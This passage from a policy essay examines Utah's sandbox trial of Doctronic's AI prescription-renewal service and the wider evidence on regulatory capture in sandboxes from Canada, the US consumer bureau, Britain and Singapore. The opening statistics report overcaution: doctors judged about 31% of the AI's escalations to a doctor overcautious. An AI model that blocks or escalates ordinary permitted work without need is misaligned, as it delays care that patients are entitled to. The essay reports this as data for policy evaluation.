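| AI recommended renewal and the first doctor agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal, the first doctor wanted more information and a second accepted it | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither doctor accepted it on the information gathered | 2 |
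| AI passed the case to a doctor, who agreed that it should | 19 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor, who thought it overcautious | 9 |

The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations, and either the first or a second doctor agreed with 97%. The AI escalated the other 28% of cases, and doctors called 31% of those escalations overcautious.

Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small without giving a number. Phase one was originally meant to cover 250 patients and hadn't ended, so the total was probably in the low hundreds at most. If it were 200 requests, the AI would have recommended about 144 renewals, including about four that neither doctor would have accepted. Four in 144 is just under 3%, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 6%.

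The 97% figure is also generous because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had objected, so the second opinion could raise the score but not lower it. If the two doctors were equally strict and had both reviewed every recommended renewal, at least one would have objected to about 15%.

That is less bad than it sounds, because doctors also disagree with each other. On the same assumption, the two doctors would have agreed with each other about 88% of the time, slightly less often than the first doctor agreed with the AI. In its slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, the office similarly said that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another.

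A more serious problem is that the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) warned that doctors under pressure to work quickly may rubber-stamp the AI's conclusions, and in the Airlock's tests some clinicians did rely too heavily on AI. The American College of Physicians argued that agreement rates alone can't show that the system is safe to work independently. The office has begun an independent review and wants a third party to check the reported data.

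About three months into the trial, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's updates page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible vulnerabilities, which the office thought unlikely to harm typical users. The office had heard that people liked the round-the-clock service and the choice of languages, but it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits and had put off measuring most of them until later phases.

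Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the office welcomed the caution and said they "aren't rushing" to reduce it. Fewer unnecessary escalations would help patients, but a system tuned to approve more would be a different product from the one the doctors reviewed. Legion's two-stage test has the same weakness unless the company keeps its AI unchanged for all 1,250 requests.

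### The Medical Licensing Board objects

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office recommending that it suspend the trial immediately. Eleven of the board's fourteen members signed the letter. They said the board had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. They also disputed that renewals are routine. A doctor has to consider side effects, new drug interactions and whether the treatment still works, and a patient who keeps renewing without that assessment may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

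The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce said that a doctor was approving every renewal in phase one, so patients were already getting the normal standard of care. Several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and the office could change or cancel the trial if it missed its safety benchmarks. The department also reminded the board that its role was advisory.

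The state was right about phase one. With a doctor approving everything, Doctronic is close to an ordinary online clinic with an unusually thorough questionnaire. But the board mainly worried about the next phases, when the AI would authorise renewals by itself, and the state answered that concern less fully in its letter. It promised that Doctronic would first have to demonstrate "consistent safety", but the contract set no figure for this.

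Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, wrote in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) that the trial deserved thoughtful analysis rather than dismissal, because many patients struggle to see a doctor and renewals are unpaid work for overloaded clinics. But she found the contract unclear about who would be responsible for the AI's errors. Doctronic's supporters can add that people already skip their medicines when renewing them is too much trouble. The company and the office both cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year from not taking their medication, although a renewal service could prevent only the deaths caused by difficulty getting a prescription.

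### What the office changed

Two weeks after refusing to suspend the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy used its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) to propose several of the changes that critics wanted.

Some of them concerned drugs. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly questioned several medicines on the list. The office proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and has since removed it, along with butalbital, an ingredient in some headache pills. It also wanted screening questions about bleeding before each renewal of a blood thinner, limits on repeat courses of steroids, and a blood test for patients on one diuretic.

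The office had also read the terms of service on Doctronic's website, in which the company stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state had been assuring people that patients kept their legal remedies, but a clause in these terms might have defeated those remedies in court. The office asked Doctronic to delete the malpractice clause and lift the damages limit for renewals, and it now bars companies in the sandbox from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm.

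The office was less strict about medical records than the critics. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but it may not show recent blood tests or a hospital's decision to stop a medicine. The office considered making access to a full record compulsory, but instead required Doctronic to offer either full record access or a free video appointment, and to note why a patient declines both. It gave several reasons, including that about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider and that clinics often renew prescriptions with little individual review.

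The office gave a weaker reason when it argued that the drug list already left out the medicines for which a full record matters most. The list includes metformin, a diabetes drug that the same memo uses as an example of a medicine for which kidney tests are relevant. The office also conceded that records matter most in long-term illness, which is what Doctronic's patients have.

These corrections were useful, but few of them required a live trial. Doctors found the doubtful drugs by reading the list, and the office found the liability clause by reading the website. They could have done both in October 2025, before the first patient used the service. That supports the board's complaint that the state should have consulted it earlier.

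The office and the board have since set up a joint working group, which discusses pilots and reviews proposals before approval. The office has also recruited an advisory group of clinicians and researchers, including Mello, and plans to have outside evaluators vet new proposals. Doctors had been involved before, but the group overseeing Doctronic's trial in July still consisted of five AI specialists and no physicians, according to ABC News.

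### Speed

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Doctronic signs; the twelve months begin |
| December 2025 | First patients |
| January 2026 | Public announcement |
| April 2026 | Board calls for suspension |
| May 2026 | First results; office proposes changes |
| July 2026 | Doctronic expects to automate renewals soon |
| October 2026 | The twelve months end |

Seven months into the trial, Doctronic was still in phase one. Its twelve-month contract began at signing, so setting up the service used up about two of those months. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy may have noticed this, because its later *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) starts Nolla's twelve months when customers can use the product.

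The office now treats any continuation of Doctronic's trial as a new decision rather than an automatic renewal. State law allows up to two twelve-month extensions, although Doctronic's contract mentions only one. A year after signing, Utah had learned a good deal about how to write such a contract but very little about how the AI performs alone. The May figures remain the main published evidence, and they describe a system in which a doctor was involved in every prescription.

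Some of this slowness is deliberate. A company that misses a benchmark can't advance, and the office would rather decide late than make an unsafe decision. If a product can't legally operate without the waiver, delay is somewhat inconvenient for patients but doesn't expose anyone to the untested version.

The queue is harder to defend. In its slides to the board, the office asked for help with about 40 new proposals. It had signed at least seven agreements between July 2024 and October 2026, or about three a year. At that pace, 40 proposals would take about 13 years. The office has been speeding up and will surely reject many of them, but it has also added reviewers and expects most applicants to go through several rounds of revision. Companies can also face a wait after signing. Constantin (2026), in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*, reported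 on 2 December that Legion was still planning to start its pilot by the end of the year.

Doctronic's main product, a free chatbot that discusses people's symptoms and health, was growing outside the sandbox. By the company's count, when it applied, the chatbot had held more than 14 million chats since September 2023 and was serving tens of thousands of people a day. The agreement covers prescription renewals and expressly excludes the company's other services. The state's doctors, lawyers and AI specialists therefore spent a year on a service with perhaps a few hundred patients, while many times that number used the chatbot every day. Utah had leverage over the renewal service because that service needed a licence.

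The office hasn't settled what should happen when a trial succeeds. Under Utah's current law, the old rule applies again once a waiver expires. In slides for the board, the office lists several alternatives, including AI that works under a doctor's supervision, approval based on clinical trials, and a licence for the AI itself after federal evaluation and a "digital residency" monitored by the state. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, favours something like the licence, with standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

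## Evidence on regulatory capture

Regulatory capture usually happens without bribery, when officials work so closely with a firm, and depend on it for so much, that they start to mistake its interests for the public's. Utah's AI office chose Doctronic, helped write its terms and defended the trial when the state's medical board objected. An office that had made an honest and correct judgment would have done the same, so capture is hard to recognise from outside.

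Larkfield's case officer could be captured in several ways. Unless she can test the program herself, she has to take the engineers' word that their repair works. She also has a stake in the result, because a failure would reflect badly on her and on the scheme. If the FCA admitted Larkfield but turned away a similar firm, it gave Larkfield a head start, even if it did not mean to.

A sandbox can have any one of these problems without the others. An official who doesn't care whether Larkfield succeeds may still believe whatever its engineers tell her, and an expert who fully understands the program may be too keen for it to succeed.

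### Allen's argument

Allen, a law professor at American University, has argued against sandboxes since 2019. She argues that officials learn nothing from a sandbox about firms that stay out because they designed a lawful product from the start, or because they insist the law doesn't apply to them, as DeepSeek did in Italy. She also argues that regulators often choose among applicants without clear criteria, which lets them pick winners. That criticism applies less to the FCA, which publishes its criteria, although its "genuinely new" criterion leaves plenty of room for judgment.

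Once a firm enters a sandbox, officials hear mostly from that firm. They may gradually adopt its views, a process scholars call cognitive capture, and complicated technology makes it harder for them to challenge its claims. Allen thinks regulators need their own technical experts to evaluate what firms tell them.

The law professor Deirdre Ahern warned that a regulator can become a "cheerleader" for a firm it has admitted to a sandbox. She pointed out that officials running a sandbox are supposed to improve choice, price and efficiency, whereas ordinary regulation exists to reduce risk. An official could pursue the sandbox's goals conscientiously and neglect reducing risk.

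Allen (2019) argues in *Sandbox Boundaries* that a regulator that champions the firms in its sandbox will be tempted to relax more rules and reluctant to tell other regulators what went wrong. Allen adds that sandboxes compete for firms, which pushes each sandbox to demand less of them. The EU's AI sandboxes could have this problem because protection from fines in one country applies in all the others, so a company has some reason to choose the least demanding authority. Some participants in a May 2026 workshop in Brussels wanted a single AI office in each country, partly to prevent companies from shopping around, according to *Sandboxing Governance Models for Trustworthy AI and Data Use* (2026), a policy note from CybeRights Center at the University of Florence.

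At the end of its test, a firm may have staff and customers but still be unable to comply with the ordinary rules. The regulator must then either close the business or make the waiver permanent, and Allen expects that it will often choose the waiver.

Each step is plausible, but Allen offers little direct evidence that sandboxes have changed how officials behave. Her best evidence for the last step comes from Canada.

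### Canada's crypto platforms

In *Sandbox Fictions*, Sarro (2025) examined how Canadian securities regulators used sandboxes to oversee online platforms where people buy and store cryptoassets such as bitcoin. Sarro compared the terms regulators gave to different platforms, then compared those terms with what the regulators said in public and what they tolerated in practice. This method cannot show what the regulators would have done without a sandbox.

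The platforms had a reason to enter because securities law broadly prohibited what they were doing. Wealthsimple was the first to register, in 2020, according to the law firm Stikeman Elliott's *Wealthsimple Digital Assets Inc. Becomes Canada's First Registered Crypto Asset Platform* (2020). In March 2021, regulators set out an "interim" approach, under which platforms registered and received exemptions from particular rules. Another law firm, Torys (2022), counted nine platforms that had done so by October 2022. According to Sarro, 19 were operating on individual waivers in early 2025, long after they had nominally left the sandbox.

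Regulators' records show that the practice went beyond crypto. *Former CSA Regulatory Sandbox / Crypto Asset Trading Platform Decisions*, a list from the Canadian Securities Administrators, the provincial regulators' umbrella group, includes AngelList, a site for investing in start-ups. Regulators issued AngelList's decision in October 2016 and amended it in 2018, 2019 and January 2023. Amendments can tighten terms as well as loosen them, but the last one came more than six years after the original decision, which is a long time for a test.

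Sarro also found that terms sometimes differed between platforms without public explanation. In 2023 and 2024, regulators tolerated trading in stablecoins even though their public statements suggested the waivers forbade it. They tended to act on a new risk only if it resembled a familiar one from ordinary securities trading, or after it had hurt enough people to draw attention to their inaction.

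They did reduce the most serious danger, that a platform's managers would steal or lose clients' assets. The Canadian exchange QuadrigaCX had collapsed in 2019, and the much larger FTX failed in 2022. Ontario's regulator also checked whether platforms were following some of their conditions, in a December 2024 review described in Cassels' *Crypto Trading Platforms, Don't Sweep This Aside* (2025).

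It is less clear whether this amounts to capture. Regulators without sandboxes also wait for visible harm, often because they have too few staff or don't understand the product. Ontario's legislature had also told its regulator to facilitate innovation, so some of the leniency may have come from following that instruction. Allen quotes Sarro's suggestion that stopping the platforms might have undermined the regulators' efforts to look friendly to innovation, but that is an inference about the regulators' motives. The unexplained differences in terms are more worrying, because outsiders could not tell whether a platform with easier conditions had deserved them.

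FAIR Canada's *Crypto Regulation in the UK* argues that Canada's firm-by-firm relief, despite its drawbacks, allowed a quicker response. Britain's comprehensive rules for crypto firms take effect in October 2027, seven years after Wealthsimple's approval in Canada. For a product that spreads quickly, seven years without specific protections might well be worse than a patchwork of waivers.

### The US consumer bureau's review

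In May 2022, the CFPB called its own sandbox and no-action letters ineffective, although regulators usually have reason to praise their own schemes. It also complained that some firms had overstated what it had granted them.

The announcement contained no figures, and the sandbox had admitted only three firms. Rohit Chopra had become director the previous October, and he preferred that companies petition for clearer rules because these would also apply to all their competitors. His bureau therefore had some reason to be harsh about a programme built around individual companies.

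The clearest example was Payactiv, which lets workers draw their earned wages before payday. In December 2020 the CFPB had confirmed that the product was not credit under federal lending rules, protecting the company from liability on that point. In June 2022 the bureau told Payactiv that it might end this protection because the company had wrongly suggested that the bureau endorsed its products. Payactiv, which wanted to change its fees quickly, then asked to leave the sandbox. Some of the funding studies suggest that investors can mistake admission to a sandbox for an endorsement, and workers who see a federal agency's name could do the same.

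Upstart's case is more relevant to AI because the company used an automated model to decide who got a loan and at what price. Its no-action letter from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau required it to report significant changes to the model before making them. In April 2022 Upstart told the bureau that it planned to add many new variables, and the bureau wanted more time to review them. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022), Upstart applied to shorten the letter's term so that it could make the changes promptly. The bureau ended the letter in June. Banking Dive reported that the bureau said in its order that the changes Upstart wanted were impossible under "the appropriate level of monitoring and review".

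The bureau's officials insisted on examining Upstart's new model, which captured officials would have approved without examining. Upstart then left the scheme, so it could change the model without the bureau's review, though lending law still applied. By insisting, the bureau lost its early view of the model. A regulator that values the information it gets from a voluntary scheme therefore has a standing reason to be lenient, even if nobody at the agency likes the firm.

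The bureau abolished both programmes in September 2022. CFPB's *Statement on Competition and Innovation* (2022) gave as one reason that the policies had not been transparent enough or involved outsiders enough. In the Payactiv case, for example, Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB terminates Payactiv sandbox approval order* (2022) notes that 96 organisations and individuals, including consumer and labour groups, urged the bureau to regulate products like Payactiv's as credit, but they wrote in October 2021, ten months after the approval.

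In December 2025, under different leadership, the bureau changed its position again and issued an opinion that early access to wages is not a loan (PYMNTS, *CFPB Says Earned Wage Access Products Are Not Loans*). The opinion gave Payactiv's industry much of what it wanted, without a sandbox. Changes of leadership seem to have influenced the bureau more than closeness to any one participant did.

### Britain and Singapore

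There is little evidence on capture from the two countries with the most influential sandboxes, because neither the funding studies nor the regulators' own reports were designed to measure it.

The available evidence can be read either way. Most of the firms that MAS admitted went on to receive a full licence, perhaps because MAS chose well, or perhaps because it found it hard to refuse firms it had supervised for months. The FCA rejected about three-quarters of its applicants, so it was not trying to please every applicant, but a high rejection rate does not show how it treated the firms it admitted. The FCA's first review reported problems, including banks that refused accounts to sandbox firms, but most were caused by parties other than the FCA, and the review did not name a case in which the FCA had misjudged a firm.

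A researcher could test for capture by comparing firms that left the FCA's sandbox with similar firms that took the ordinary route to a licence. If the sandbox firms attracted more complaints but no more enforcement, that would be a warning sign but not proof, because their products are newer and new products probably attract more complaints anyway.

### Replies to the critics

Sandboxes are not unique in depending on firms' information, since ordinary supervision does too. Drug companies run the trials on which regulators judge their drugs, and banks calculate many of the figures they report. This comparison is a weaker answer to the rest of Allen's argument, because an ordinary supervisor applies rules that somebody else wrote for the whole industry, whereas a sandbox official negotiates terms with the firm that has to follow them.

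Capture might also matter less when uptake is low, because a small programme can't do much damage. Allen herself notes that Arizona's sandbox had one participant in April 2025 and thirteen former ones from the previous five years. But officials with few participants need them to succeed, and might lower their standards to attract more. Nevada is a counterexample, since its officials refused both applicants and ended up with no participants.

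Other defenders of sandboxes acknowledge the problem. In a paper that the Mercatus Center published in summary, Brian Knight and Trace Mitchell treat a place in a sandbox as a privilege that the government grants to some firms at their competitors' expense. They think whether this risk outweighs the benefits depends on the circumstances, and they propose extending the same relief to all similar firms.

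Nabil, another defender, agrees that similar competitors should get the same relief for the same length of time. He also warns that under strict novelty tests, a regulator could reject a firm with a cheaper or better version of a product because a sandbox participant already offered it. Singapore rejected most applicants to Sandbox Plus on similar grounds.

Giving rivals the same waiver would deal with favouritism, but officials would depend just as much on firms for information. It would also weaken the cap on users. If ten companies each test an agent on 10,000 people, 100,000 people are exposed, and the regulator has ten tests to watch. With no limit on the number of firms, the waiver would change the law without a legislature's approval. But admitting rivals might make fast-moving companies more willing to join, since none would lose ground by waiting.

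### Testing the safeguards

According to Buscemi and colleagues, the OECD recommends involving consumers and civil society in sandboxes to avoid capture. The CybeRights Center's note, written mostly by academics, lawyers and officials, goes into more detail. It recommends substantive public exit reports, officials with enough expertise, time and independence to investigate, and seats on the relevant committees for groups such as patients and trade unions. The note collects expert opinion and doesn't test whether these measures work, but other sandboxes provide some evidence.

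Exit reports would help later regulators most. One argument for publishing failures is that a sandbox that reports only successes isn't serving its purpose. In the EU, however, a company can stop publication, and is most likely to do so after a failure. An exit report also arrives after the test, which may be too late for a product that gains millions of users in weeks. Utah did better by publishing Doctronic's contract during the trial, so doctors could read the list of drugs and object to some of them.

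Evaluators are useful only if they ask the right people. The two evaluations of Britain's AI Airlock relied heavily on participants, who would probably be very satisfied with a captured regulator. In Utah, the doctors who scored Doctronic's AI worked for Doctronic. The independent board that monitored Merck's vaccine trial is a better model. Another proposal is for officials to review one another's judgments. This would take few resources, and a colleague who hadn't worked with the firm would have less reason to defend it.

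Outside groups need a say before a product launches. The 96 signatories wrote after Payactiv was approved, and Utah's medical board learned of Doctronic's agreement only once patients were using the service. Both groups objected to decisions that officials had already made and had to defend. Consulting outside groups earlier takes money, and the CybeRights Center's contributors warn against inviting people on terms that only well-resourced organisations can meet.

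Professional boards have knowledge that an AI office lacks, but they also have their own interests. A doctor or lawyer may object to an AI service because it is unsafe or because it is a competitor, and may not be sure which. Ford and Ashkenazy (2022), in *The Legal Innovation Sandbox*, argue that sandboxes suit legal services better than financial technology. Allen accepts part of their reasoning, that a controlled experiment can open up a closed profession with little incentive to change. Giving a board a veto would protect patients from a captured AI office but not from a captured board. Letting the board see the plan and publish an objection that the office must answer would provide most of the benefit.

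None of these measures would have prevented Canada's lingering waivers. Sarro asks when regulators should have to replace firm-by-firm waivers with general rules, and a statute could set a deadline. He also suggests dropping innovation as a goal in itself and using sandboxes to find better ways to protect consumers. Officials with that goal would have less reason to see a failed test as a failure of the sandbox.

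### When millions of people use the product

None of this evidence follows a sandbox product to millions of users, so any claim about how scale would affect capture is an inference. Withdrawing an agent like Muse would disrupt the routines of millions of people, whereas withdrawing Larkfield's program during its test would inconvenience 400. Muse's maker could mobilize those users, as well as its lobbyists, against the regulator. The regulator would also have to explain why it had let the product grow. If it had raised the user cap tenfold every week, it would have approved the product three more times between 10,000 and 10 million users, and each approval would make it more embarrassing to admit a mistake.

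Canada is the closest case. Regulators there let established platforms keep their exemptions, which is consistent with Allen's account of exit. It is also consistent with officials finding tailored conditions convenient and never getting around to writing general rules.

Wide use alone doesn't stop governments from acting against a product, as Italy's order against DeepSeek and the American order against Anthropic's models showed. But the officials had not sponsored the product beforehand in either case, and nobody has observed how they act when a product is both sponsored and widely used.

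A sandbox could also make it easier to stop a popular product, because the company would already have agreed to a stopping rule and the regulator would have the data. For that to work, someone other than the officials who admitted the company should decide whether the rule has been met. A freeze on new users should then start automatically, so that nobody has to admit an error first.

A company could still leave, as Upstart did. Utah can be strict with Doctronic because the company needs the state's waiver. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot needs no waiver, so a regulator that wanted to keep seeing its data would have to avoid annoying it.
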